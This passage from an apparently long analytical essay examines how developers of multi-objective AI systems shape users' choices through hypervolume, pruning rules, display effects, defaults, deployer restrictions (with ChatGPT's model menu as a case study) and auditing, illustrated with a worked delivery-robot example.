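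As in the other experiments, the models were small and trained only once, and reward models did the scoring. The tests of merging covered only the halfway points. The results are good evidence that a dial can be inaccurate, but much weaker evidence of how inaccurate a current system's dial would be.

### Hypervolume

To compare two approximate fronts, researchers usually give each a single score. The most common one is hypervolume. The developer picks a reference point that is worse than every policy, and measures the region of scores that are better than the reference point but no better than some policy in the set. With two objectives the region is an area. For a faster policy with scores $(p_1, p_2)$, a safer one with scores $(q_1, q_2)$ and a reference point $(r_1, r_2)$, it is

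$$H = (p_1 - r_1)(p_2 - r_2) + (q_1 - r_1)(q_2 - p_2)$$

Suppose the robot's developer can show only two policies and picks the pair with the largest hypervolume. With the reference point at (0,0), B and E score 8 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 45, and A and B score 10 × 1 + 8 × 4 = 42. B and E score highest of all six pairs, so the user can choose the safest policy but not the fastest.

If the reference point moves to (0,−5), A and B score 10 × 6 + 8 × 4 = 92, while B and E score 8 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 85. A and B become the best pair, and E, the safest policy, is dropped. Lowering the reference point adds a strip to the bottom of each pair's area, and the strip's width equals the speed of the pair's fastest policy. The best pair changes once the reference point for safety falls below −1.5.

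With the first reference point the courier firm loses its favourite policy, and with the second the hospital does, even though the policies themselves haven't changed. A developer who sets the reference point at the worst scores she saw during training could end up at −5 because one early prototype was unusually dangerous.

Changing how an objective is measured can have the same effect. Taking the square root of every safety score doesn't change which policies are in the Pareto set, but with the reference point back at (0,0), A and B now have the larger hypervolume, 19.9 compared with 18.8.

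Hypervolume also affects which methods researchers regard as best. Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight simulated tasks with discrete actions. Their main method had the best average rank on hypervolume, 1.75. It also ranked first on average utility for users with a range of preferences, at 3.12, but the next method had 3.38 and the margins of error overlapped. Another method ranked first on how evenly the policies were spaced, with 2.38 compared with 3.25 for theirs. They treat hypervolume and average utility as the primary scores because spacing measures geometry and not quality. That is reasonable, but a developer who wanted to show users an even spread of options could rank the methods differently.

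### Rules for showing a few policies

*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) studies pruning, which means choosing a fixed number of policies from a Pareto set that is too large for anyone to read. It compares three rules, all of which measure the distance between two policies by adding up the differences in their scores, so B and E are 7 + 5 = 12 apart.

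Uniformity makes the two most similar policies on display as different as possible. Coverage makes sure no missing policy is far from the nearest one on display. Directed coverage, which Boehmer and Wittmann introduce, counts only what a user loses. If the developer shows B in place of A, directed coverage counts the two points of speed the user loses but not the four points of safety she gains.

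Here is what each rule would show from the robot's Pareto set, with hypervolume for comparison.

| Rule | One policy | Two policies | Three policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | no preference | A, E | A, C, E |
| Coverage | C | B, E | A, B, E or A, C, E |
| Directed coverage | B | B, E | A, B, E |
| Hypervolume from (0,0) | B | B, E | B, C, E |
| Hypervolume from (0,−5) | B | A, B | A, B, E |

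When only three policies can be shown, uniformity drops B, directed coverage drops C, and hypervolume from (0,0) drops A. Each rule represents the set well by its own standard, but each omits a different customer's favourite policy.

To compare the rules more systematically, Boehmer and Wittmann treat pruning as an election with several winners, where the policies are the candidates and the objectives are the voters. They propose five axioms, or requirements, that a good rule might meet.

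| Axiom | Requirement | What it values | Rule that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A displayed policy keeps its place if its scores improve | Better performance | Directed coverage |
| Split-proofness | Replacing a policy with two almost identical ones never puts both on display | Avoiding near duplicates | Uniformity |
| Extremism monotonicity | A displayed policy with the highest or lowest score on an objective keeps its place if that score becomes more extreme | Distinctness | Uniformity |
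| Standout consistency | A policy always appears if its smallest lead over any rival exceeds every rival's lead over it | High total performance | Directed coverage |
| Outlier consistency | A policy always appears, given at least two places, if it is farther from every other policy than any two of the others are from each other | Unusual options | Coverage |

The first axiom is the hardest to object to, and two of the rules break it. With room for one policy, the coverage rule shows C, which is at most 11 away from any other policy. If the developer improved C's safety from 6 to 8, C would be 13 away from A. B is at most 12 away from any other policy, so improving C would cause the rule to show B instead.

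The third axiom is more debatable, because a policy can become more distinct by getting worse. If the developer uses uniformity to choose which two policies to show, and A's safety falls from 1 to −5, A is even farther from E and is still shown. Someone who wants to know the full range of what the robot can do might approve of this, but a pedestrian might not.

Standout consistency favours policies with high total scores, which assumes that a point of speed can make up for a point of safety. All three rules add points across different objectives, so their results depend on the scales used. If the developer scored safety out of 100, directed coverage would pick E instead of B as its single policy.

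None of the three rules meets all five axioms, and Boehmer and Wittmann leave open whether any rule could meet a given combination. They think the best aim depends on the context and on what the person choosing needs. With two objectives, a program can quickly find the best selection under any of the three rules. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more, so no known method stays fast as the list of policies grows. A developer with many policies may therefore have to approximate the best selection even after she has chosen a rule.

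Their experiments used 13 standard mathematical test problems and six problems with simulated agents. When a front had more than 200 policies, they kept a random 200. On the simulated-agent problems, with a tenth of the policies displayed, the three rules' selections had hypervolumes within about 2% of one another on average. But the worst-represented policy was on average about 3.5 times as far from its nearest displayed neighbour under directed coverage as under coverage. A developer who checked only hypervolume might conclude that the choice of rule hardly mattered.

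No people chose from these selections, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would have ended up with a different policy. The analogy with voting also treats speed and safety as the voters, rather than the courier, the florist and the hospital. If the developer knew that these three were her only users, she could compare pairs of policies by adding up the utility each user would get from the better option for them. A and E give a total of 23.7, and B and E give 23.3, so she would show A and E. With a second florist, B and E would win by 29.8 to 29.2. Developers can't apply a rule like this without knowing who their users are, and they often prune because they don't know.

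### How the display affects the selection

Leaving out a policy can matter even if nobody would have selected it, because its presence can change how people choose among the others. Osika and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose, and that the context affects the result.

One such influence is the compromise effect, which *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) describes for products on a Pareto front with two desirable qualities. In many settings, people choose a product more often when it is the middle option of three than when it is at one end. If the robot's developer shows A, B and C, B is the compromise. If she shows B, C and E, B is the fastest and least safe robot on the screen, and C is the compromise. If the effect holds here, fewer people will pick B from the second list, even among those who would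 never have considered A. The paper is mainly about algorithms for learning from such choices, and it cites earlier research for the effect rather than measuring it.

Another is the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) describes the version in which the decoy is worse in every respect than one option but not than another. People rarely choose the decoy, but adding it consistently makes them more likely to choose the option that dominates it. The paper lists studies that found decoy effects in many kinds of choices, including health plans, political candidates, cameras and restaurants.

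Policy D is this kind of decoy, because B dominates it and A, C and E do not. Showing D would probably push users towards B, which is a reason for the developer to return only the Pareto set. Keeping D on the list with a note, as suggested, would help the nurse who wants a robot at walking pace, but D might influence everyone else. *Maximin Safety* adds that a decoy can work even when people only remember it as a recent option, so telling users about a withdrawn policy may not be neutral either.

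In *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, Chen and Sakai (2023) found some evidence of the decoy effect in two public datasets of people using search engines. Documents were more likely to be clicked, and received higher usefulness scores, when a decoy accompanied them. Since the data came from existing records, other differences between the result pages could explain part of the association. A fuller study, *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), proposes a measure of how vulnerable a search system is to the effect, and a developer could check her own display for a similar vulnerability. However, choosing among delivery policies is slower and more deliberate than clicking on search results, so the effect may differ in size.

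Large sets leave the developer with more decisions about presentation. Osika and colleagues describe a common chart that draws each policy as a line crossing one vertical axis per objective. With many policies, the lines become hard to tell apart, so software may highlight a few, such as the best policy for each objective, even though these extremes may not suit anyone. Software can also group policies by their scores or by how they work, and the two methods can produce different groups. B and C are the closest pair by score, so a program might label them both "balanced" and show one as an example. The groups and the order in which they appear may affect what people pick. Measuring that would require showing different people the same policies in different arrangements.

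### Letting the user steer the search

The main reply to all this is that the developer can show the user a few policies, ask for feedback, and use it to decide what to compute next, instead of computing and pruning a whole set first. Ceyhan describes several ways of asking. In some methods, the user names target scores. In a method called NIMBUS, the user says which objectives should improve, which should stay as they are and which may get worse. The computation then focuses on trade-offs that interest the user, who learns what is possible along the way.

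This answers much of the complaint about weight grids and pruning. The florist who sees only A and E can ask for something in between, even if the developer never guessed anyone would want it. But the user's early answers now determine which policies she can choose from later.

Zeng's own contribution is an interactive version of PGMORL. After each round of training, the user picks her favourite policy so far. If its score on an objective is $z$, a policy qualifies for further training only if it scores at least

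$$\ell(z) = z - \delta\sqrt{|z|}$$

on that objective, where δ sets how much slack to allow. Suppose a user picks B and δ is 0.5. The limits are about 6.6 for speed and 3.9 for safety, and only B meets both. If she had picked C, the limits would have been 3 and about 4.8, and both B and C would have qualified.

Suppose that further training of E would have led to a policy F with scores of 7 and 9. The florist would value F at 8 and B at 6.5. But the florist picks B in the first round, the search stops developing E, and F never appears. F lies well within the limits, but E does not. Users can return to older policies in the archive, but the florist has no reason to go back to E.

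Zeng acknowledges the risk of getting stuck in this way. In tests on two simulated tasks, the interactive method could find a preferred policy faster than the ordinary one when the simulated user gave more weight to one objective. These users were formulas with fixed weights, so the tests didn't account for people getting tired, changing their minds or learning from what they see. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the benefit that interactive methods are meant to offer real people.

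Experiments with people suggest that the starting point can affect which solution they choose. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) gave subjects a problem with three objectives and a continuous range of solutions, and compared two interactive methods. The Zionts and Wallenius method infers weights from subjects' pairwise judgements, while the other lets them search freely. The first method anchored subjects, pulling their final answers towards the starting point. With free search the effect was not significant, though it may still have been present. Buchanan and Corner suggest that a method's structure affects how strongly it anchors people, so a developer who picks the method may also be picking how much her starting point influences the result.

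Anchoring can also occur when an analyst asks someone to assign values to scores. In one common procedure, the analyst might ask which speed is halfway in value between 1 and 10, and suggest a number to start from. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* tested this procedure in an experiment with 320 subjects and found that the starting number could affect the answer. It also considered remedies, including adding a second anchor on the opposite side and using no anchor.

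Free search also has problems. In *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990) had management students use a visual free-search method on two realistic problems. The students persistently made intransitive choices, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. When someone has such preferences, her final selection depends on which comparisons come up and when she stops. The students also settled on a solution unexpectedly quickly. They may have found what they wanted or stopped exploring too soon.

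Some methods try to prevent anchoring. E-NAUTILUS, which Zeng's method draws on, starts from a point that is bad on every objective, so the user can improve at each step without giving anything up. For the robot this point would be (1,1), the worst speed and the worst safety in the Pareto set. But each step still rules out part of the front. If the user moves to an intermediate point at (4,4), the method will next offer only improvements on that point, which excludes A and E, the fastest and the safest robots, even though she never compared either with anything.

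A conversational system also has to interpret what the user says. ParetoChat, developed by Ceyhan at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, uses a language model to turn requests in ordinary language into settings for an optimiser. In simulations with an artificial user, it needed to evaluate fewer solutions than established methods, but its results were less consistent in quality. When Ceyhan applied it to past decisions about which courier should take which order, it sometimes mistranslated the preferences. His remedy is to show people the settings and let them make corrections. ParetoChat also deliberately prevents users from changing the problem, for instance by adding a constraint, so a user can ask for a safer robot but cannot add privacy as a new objective.

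Interactive search works best when the person who steers it also uses the result. If the courier firm steers the training and the developer later offers the archive to the hospital, the hospital may find a dozen refinements of A and no policy as safe as E.

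## Who makes the final choice: defaults, deploying organisations and users

A hospital may switch on its new robot before anyone there has read the list of policies. The robot needs a policy to cross its first junction, so the developer must install a default policy that runs until somebody selects another. She needs a default again whenever a robot changes hands or an update replaces the listed policies.

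If the developer makes B the default, the robot acts as though B ranked above A, C and E for every owner who never selects an option, whatever that owner would have preferred. The robot needs no further value completion, because it can run without a ranking of A, C and E. Although the developer avoided ranking A against E, she has put B above both for all of these owners.

### Looking for a neutral default

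A developer who doesn't want to favour anyone might weight speed and safety equally. With the current scores, B then comes out ahead, but the result changes if she measures speed in a different unit.

| Unit of speed | A | B | C | E | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.5 | B |
| One that triples the numbers | 15.5 | 14.5 | 9 | 6.5 | A |
| One that halves the numbers | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.25 | E |

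The robots are no faster or slower than before. Multiplying the speed scores by a factor $k$ and then weighting the columns equally is the same as putting a weight of

$$w = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

on speed in the original unit. B is best when that weight is between 5/12 and 2/3, so B is the default for factors between 5/7 and 2. Above that range the default is A, and below it E. If the original scores were speeds in kilometres per hour, converting them to miles per hour would multiply them by about 0.62 and change the default from B to E.

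The developer can remove the effect of units by rescaling each column so that the worst score in the Pareto set becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. B then totals 7/9 + 4/9, or about 1.22, while A and E total 1 each and C 0.89. This assumes that going from the slowest robot to the fastest is worth as much as going from the most dangerous to the safest. It also makes the default depend on which other policies she happened to train. If she added one with a speed of 19 and a safety score of 1, B's total would fall to 0.83, and the new policy and E would tie for first at 1, even though neither B nor what any owner wants would have changed.

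Another popular candidate is the knee point, where the front bends most sharply, so that moving in either direction gives up a lot of one objective for a little of the other. Under one common definition, the knee point is the policy farthest above the straight line joining the two extreme policies. With two objectives, this is the same as rescaling the columns and weighting them equally, so the result is again B and rests on the same assumption.

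She could also choose the middle policy on the front. When she lines up the four policies by speed, B and C share the middle. If she trains one more policy between A and B, B becomes the middle of five, and if she trains one between C and E, C does. This rule favours whichever end of the front she explored more thoroughly.

Keeping the status quo means running whatever the owner's previous robot ran. This avoids disruption for owners who have arranged their routes around the old behaviour. But if the earlier robots ran A because the first customers were courier firms, every later customer gets the trade-off chosen for couriers.

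Under forced choice, the robot stays parked until the owner selects a policy. Staying parked is still a default, one that gives perfect safety and no deliveries. Forced choice suits a hospital with an engineer who can study the table, but a busy florist may tap the first policy on the screen.

Finally, the developer could choose the default at random, but she would have to decide what to randomise. If each of the four policies is equally likely, a quarter of the robots whose owners don't select will run A. If she instead draws a random weight on speed between 0 and 1 for each robot and installs the best policy for that weight, a third of these robots will run A, a quarter B, five-twelfths E and none C. Either method gives every owner the same chance of receiving each policy, but a pedestrian who meets A on a crowded pavement might reasonably expect a better explanation than that it was chosen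 at random.

Evidence about the people concerned gives a better reason for a default than any of these formulas. Harland and colleagues, whose agent changes policy when a user seems displeased, suggest using what the agent learns to update an estimate of average preferences and so improve the starting policy for new users. Learning from users' selections instead would require care. If the system counted every owner who never opened the menu as a supporter of B, B's apparent popularity would partly reflect the developer's decision to make it the default.

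### How strongly people stick to defaults

Experiments on defaults typically compare an opt-out version of a decision, in which people get an option unless they decline it, with an opt-in version, in which they get it only if they ask. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 such comparisons with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default moved people towards it by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, about 27 more people in every hundred ended up with the option when it was the default.

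The effect varied a great deal. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 comparisons, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two. Defaults had more influence on consumer decisions and less on environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Both could apply to a robot that arrives running B, since the buyer may assume the developer recommends B and may come to see B as the robot's normal behaviour.

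Jachimowicz and colleagues tested whether journals publish mainly the studies in which a default works. They found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

Later research on nudges gives more reason for caution. Nudges change how a choice is presented but leave people free to pick any option, and defaults are one kind. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nine kinds of nudge and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (0.45 in the version first published). Defaults had a larger effect than average, at 0.62 in the first version.

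Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for unpublished failures. The overall average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The average for structure, a category that includes defaults and changes to the range of options, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with the evidence almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study that reported several, the average for structure was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They did not report a separate figure for defaults.

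Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found average effects close to zero after correcting for bias, but they name defaults as an exception to the title's claim. Their evidence for the exception is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so this is not independent support.

Some nudges can have substantial effects even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post presenting a further reanalysis of the data, points out that the corrected models imply a wide spread of effects around the average. The models assume that this spread is symmetrical, so they can account for 91% of the estimates being positive only if researchers left many negative results unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did very little and a few did a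 lot. The post estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

Defaults also seem to matter more when people have little time. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they took longer. An owner setting up the robot between two deliveries may therefore be more influenced by a default than a hospital committee that meets twice to discuss it.

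Defaults have shifted choices substantially in many studies, but nobody can assume that a default will change the choices of 27 people in a hundred in a new setting. Most of the experiments also concern a single option that people accept or refuse, while the robot's owner has four policies to compare.

An owner who selects nothing gets the default even if it has no psychological pull, so this effect does not depend on any of these estimates. A company can check its own records to find out how often this happens.

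### The menu in ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT offers users a trade-off between speed and depth. Its reasoning models work through a problem before answering, while its other models reply almost at once. Before August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to pick one from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that sent some questions to a reasoning model automatically.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The software developer Willison (2025) took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to upgrade.

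That seems right, but the figures leave several things open. They count daily use, so someone who picked a reasoning model once a week would be missing on most days. Some users presumably knew about the reasoning models and preferred a quick answer. Altman also didn't separate users switched by the router from those who had switched themselves. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) adds that OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning around this time, which may have encouraged people to use it.

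In the earlier robot example, figures this low would remove almost all of the benefit of offering a choice, although every owner would have the full menu. Average utility rose from 6.5 to 8.2 when the courier, florist and hospital each selected a policy. If only 7% of each group selected one and the rest kept B, the average would be 6.6. The loss would be smaller if the owners with the most to gain were also the most likely to look at the menu.

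OpenAI partly reversed the change in December 2025. It stopped automatic switching for users on its free and low-cost Go plans and gave them a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason in the release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, was "To maximise choice". Journalists suggested other motives. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* stressed the expense of the larger models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggested that most users don't want to wait.

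Free users could still choose a reasoning model after the change, but those who never opened the menu no longer got one automatically. A developer who counted only the available options would miss this. Figures for reasoning use before and after December would help test the default's influence, because December's change reversed August's.

Low use can also lead a company to remove an option. According to TheWinCentral's *ChatGPT new model picker update*, OpenAI later retired a setting called Thinking-Light because very few paying subscribers used it. Perhaps few people wanted it, or perhaps few found it, but those who did use it lost it. Similarly, a developer who removed the robot's least popular policies would remove any that her default had kept people from trying.

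By late October 2026, ChatGPT offered the choice as a slider, and the levels available to users depended partly on what they paid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers can use Medium and High, but Extra High requires a more expensive plan. Free users get a smaller model called Luna, with a separate option to make it think for longer.

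Around July, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether this kind of arrangement leaves free users worse off. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer had access to the company's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default. Both can be right, since a default can improve while users' options narrow.

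A user who actively selects a model option can still leave later decisions to the company. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model at the same level of effort, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it. OpenAI also sets the default for subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. It automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium, even if they would have chosen something else.

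### From developer to deployer to user

Many systems reach their users through a deployer, an organisation that offers the developer's product to others. Suppose a leasing company rents the delivery robots to local businesses. It removes E because slow robots earn less, and makes A the default. If $S_1$ is the set the developer supplies, $S_2$ the part that the deployer passes on and $d$ the default, then for a user with utility function $u$

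$$u(d) \;\le\; \max_{P \in S_2} u(P) \;\le\; \max_{P \in S_1} u(P)$$

For the hospital that puts 0.9 of the weight on safety, the default is worth 1.9 points, C is worth 5.8 and E is worth 9.1. The hospital loses 3.3 points when E is removed and cannot recover them. It loses another 3.9 if it keeps the default, but it can recover those by opening the menu and selecting C.

ChatGPT has a similar chain. In Business and Enterprise workspaces, administrators may control which models employees can use. The deployer may also get a different default from other customers. For example, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, with the feature off by default for Enterprise customers (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), so an employee there can use one only after somebody else has switched the feature on.

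Other behaviour is outside the user's control. OpenAI trained protections into GPT-5.6 and added real-time checks, and the model may refuse some biological and cybersecurity requests. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could send individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model. A user who had selected one model could therefore receive an answer from another. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison reproduced that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

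Developers also publish general rules about who may change what. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override the highest rules. Businesses can adjust others, and users can adjust some of the rest within the limits those businesses set. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses adjust Claude's defaults within them, and users make further changes where the business allows it. The constitution also protects users against businesses. For example, a business cannot have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

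Under rules like these, a user's freedom to choose depends on two organisations, and she may not know which of them removed an option.

It is hard to say how these decisions are usually divided. Osika and colleagues reported in 2023 that few systematic studies had examined who the decision makers are, what support they need and when. Much of the research relied on researchers' own assumptions or, at best, anecdotes. The pattern in the following table is therefore a generalisation from individual cases.

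| Choice | Who usually makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Developer, sometimes with officials or the deployer | Researchers named the values for a simulated car |
| Measures | Developer, sometimes with expert advice | A Vietnamese committee suggested the flood penalty for Hanoi |
| Assumptions about preferences | Designer of the algorithm | Methods that use weighted sums never return C |
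| Policies computed | Developer | Pinterest's system learned from 49 weight settings |
| Policies shown | Developer, then deployer | Workspace administrators control access to ChatGPT models |
| Default | Developer, sometimes changed by the deployer | OpenAI gave free users a fast model |
| Final selection | Deployer's staff, a professional or the user | Pinterest's staff chose for its users, and physicians for their patients |

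The developer appears in most rows, while the person the system serves appears only in the last, where others often choose for her. Even an official decision maker may depend on someone else. Osika and colleagues note that most tools for exploring a Pareto set are meant for experts, but the decision may belong to a city council without that expertise. An analyst who runs the software and brings the council three charts may influence the result more than the councillors realise.

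### When keeping the default is a choice

Defenders of deferral can reply that people who keep a default have often made a decision. The florist may compare all four policies, decide that B suits it and leave the settings alone. The developer will have no record of a selection, just as if the owner had never looked. Accepting a default without studying it can also be sensible if the differences are small or the developer knows much more than the owner.

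A developer can find out how many owners depend on the default by varying it. Suppose she ships some robots with B as the default and others, picked at random, with E. Let $s_B$ be the share of owners who end up with B in the first group, and $s_E$ the share who end up with B in the second. If nobody avoids a policy just because it is the default, then

$$s_B - s_E$$

is the share who run B only because it came with the robot. If 80% end up with B in the first group and 30% in the second, 30% would run B under either default, 20% would run something else under either, and 50% run B only when it is the default.

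On the same assumption, the 27-point difference reported by Jachimowicz and colleagues means that the default settled the outcome for about 27 people in a hundred, and the other 73 would have had the same outcome whatever the default. This is an average over very different decisions, but it is evidence against the idea that whoever sets the default makes the choice for everyone.

The subtraction can't show why the 50% kept B. Some may have trusted the developer's judgement, some may not have cared, and some may never have known there was a menu. The developer can learn more by asking a sample of these owners to choose again a few weeks later, with the scores visible and nothing preselected. Owners who pick B again probably endorse it. She could also ask them what they would gain and lose by switching. An owner who keeps B knowing that E is twice as safe but an eighth as fast has made the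 trade-off herself.

Telling owners that B is only a default may change less than one would expect. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, how easily a nudge influences people depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are told about the nudge. This gives the defenders some support, since it suggests that many people who accept a default were already inclined towards it. But it also means that an on-screen notice is poor evidence that the remaining owners made an informed choice.

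Trust in the developer needs a similar check. A hospital has good reason to trust her about how the robots behave, but she has no comparable expertise in how much speed the hospital should give up for its patients' safety. If she picked B because most of her customers are couriers and florists, trusting her engineering gives the hospital no reason to keep B.

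## Auditing and disclosing the choices behind a Pareto set

A hospital whose robot arrived running policy B can read the scores of the four policies on its menu, but it can't learn from them why the developer counted only speed and safety, discarded policy D, or made B the default. An auditor with access to the developer's records and simulator could find those reasons. The auditor could also estimate how much each choice matters to the hospital, which takes much more work than listing the choices.

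### Finding out who decided what

An audit starts with a list of the upstream choices, who made each one, and which alternatives they considered. The developer may not remember all of this. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, point out that building a model can take so long that modellers forget some of their own assumptions. Their chapter describes a seven-rule checklist for examining models that inform public decisions, and one of the rules is to go "assumption hunting".

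Researchers in the Netherlands tried this on an estimate of the harm from overhead power lines. In 2000 the Dutch Health Council reported a fairly consistent association between living near the lines and childhood leukaemia. The government asked a national institute how many extra cases there would be if the lines were the cause, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 a year, compared with about 110 cases in total. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how De Jong and colleagues examined this calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which the institute had never stated. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result, and De Jong and colleagues assessed the support for each. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. The workshop also found that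 the most troublesome assumptions were in figures the institute had taken from other fields before it began its own calculation.

The robot's developer may have imported a choice in the same way, for instance by taking her definition of a near miss from a study of cars. An auditor who examined only the developer's own decisions would overlook that choice.

It also helps to see exactly what a developer told a system to maximise. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of software that predicts health risks for 200 million Americans a year and guides the distribution of care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs instead of needs. Black patients historically had less access to care, so the software recommended too few of them for help. The researchers who discovered this said their data were unusual because they included the software's objective as well as its inputs and outputs.

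### Measuring the scores again

The auditor should retest the returned policies before comparing them, because the developer kept some of them for doing well in her trials, and a few may have done well by luck. Suppose she tried ten versions of B, each with a true safety score of 5, and her estimates had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten estimates would be about 6.5 on average. Fresh trials would remove this bias.

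Laufer and colleagues describe the same problem in finance. A well-known method for choosing a mix of investments put too much weight on the assets with the largest estimation errors. Investors who used it did worse than those who split their money equally.

Next, the auditor can score the returned policies by other measures, such as the worst trip instead of the average. This takes little computation because the policies already exist, and it can expose a policy that looks good on only one measure. But it can't find the policies the developer would have trained if she had used a different measure. He has to repeat the search to find those, as the Red River researchers did.

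He should also change several choices together. Saltelli and colleagues, borrowing a comparison from the book *The Flaw of Averages*, write that nobody can test a scaffold made of several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time. For example, the earlier user puts half her weight on privacy but picks B because the developer shows her only speed and safety scores.

| What the auditor changes | Her pick | Its utility to her |
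|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 4.25 |
| Shows privacy scores for the four policies on offer | E | 4.75 |
| Puts D back on the list, but compares only speed and safety | B | 4.25 |
| Puts D back and counts privacy | D | 7 |

If the auditor tried the two changes separately and added up the gains, he would conclude that this user had lost half a point because of the developer's choices. She actually lost 2.75 points. According to Lo Piano and colleagues, most modellers who test the sensitivity of nutrition and public health evaluations still vary one factor at a time.

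### Comparing the user's influence with the developer's

An auditor who has results for several users and several versions of the set can estimate how much of the variation comes from the users and how much from the versions. Saltelli and colleagues favour methods that divide the variance of a result among the inputs and their combinations.

In an earlier example, one developer offered all four policies and another never trained E. The courier ended up with a safety score of 1 from either developer, while the hospital got 10 from the first and 6 from the second. The average of these four results is 4.5, and their variance splits as follows:

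$$14.25 = \underbrace{12.25}_{\text{user}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{developer}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{combination}}$$

The courier's average is 1 and the hospital's is 8, so each is 3.5 points from the overall average, and 3.5 squared is 12.25. The developers' averages, 5.5 and 3.5, are each one point away. The last term arises because replacing the developer affects the hospital but not the courier. The difference between users therefore accounts for 86% of the variance in safety, which supports a claim to have deferred the choice.

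But the percentage depends on whom the auditor tests. If he had tested two hospitals and no courier, both would have picked E from the first developer's set and C from the second's, and the difference between developers would have accounted for all the variance. He should therefore publish the results for each kind of user and explain why he chose those users.

### Expected utility and maximum utility loss

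*Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues, 2015) proposed two measures for comparing multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) algorithms that return sets of policies. An auditor can use the same measures to find out what users lose when a developer shows them only some of her policies.

Expected utility is the average over an assumed population, if everyone picks her favourite from the set $S$:

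$$\text{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{P \in S} u(P)\right]$$

Maximum utility loss is the most that anyone in an assumed class of users $\mathcal{U}$ loses by choosing from $S$ instead of from the best set available, $S^*$:

$$\text{MUL}(S) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\left[\max_{P \in S^*} u(P) - \max_{P \in S} u(P)\right]$$

To apply these to the robot, we assume that every user has a weighted-sum utility and that the weight $w$ on speed is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected utility is about 7.88 when all four policies are shown.

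If the developer shows only A and B, users with a weight below 5/12 lose their favourite, E, and settle for B. Each of them loses

$$(10 - 9w) - (5 + 3w) = 5 - 12w$$

so a user who cares only about safety loses 5 points. The average loss across all users is

$$\int_0^{5/12}(5 - 12w)\,dw = \frac{25}{24} \approx 1.04$$

If she shows B and E instead, users with a weight $w$ above 2/3 can no longer choose A. Their loss is $6w - 4$, which is at most 2 and averages about 0.33 across all users. The table adds the remaining pair of these three policies and shows how the averages change for narrower groups of users.

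| Policies shown | Largest loss | Average loss, all weights | Average loss, weights of 2/3 and above | Average loss, weights from 5/12 to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| B and E | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| A and E | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.5 |

A and E are the best pair both when weights are spread evenly and when the aim is to limit the largest loss, but they are the worst pair for people like the florist. Users who care mostly about speed lose nothing if they are shown A and B, but a safety-minded user loses more with that pair than with either of the others.

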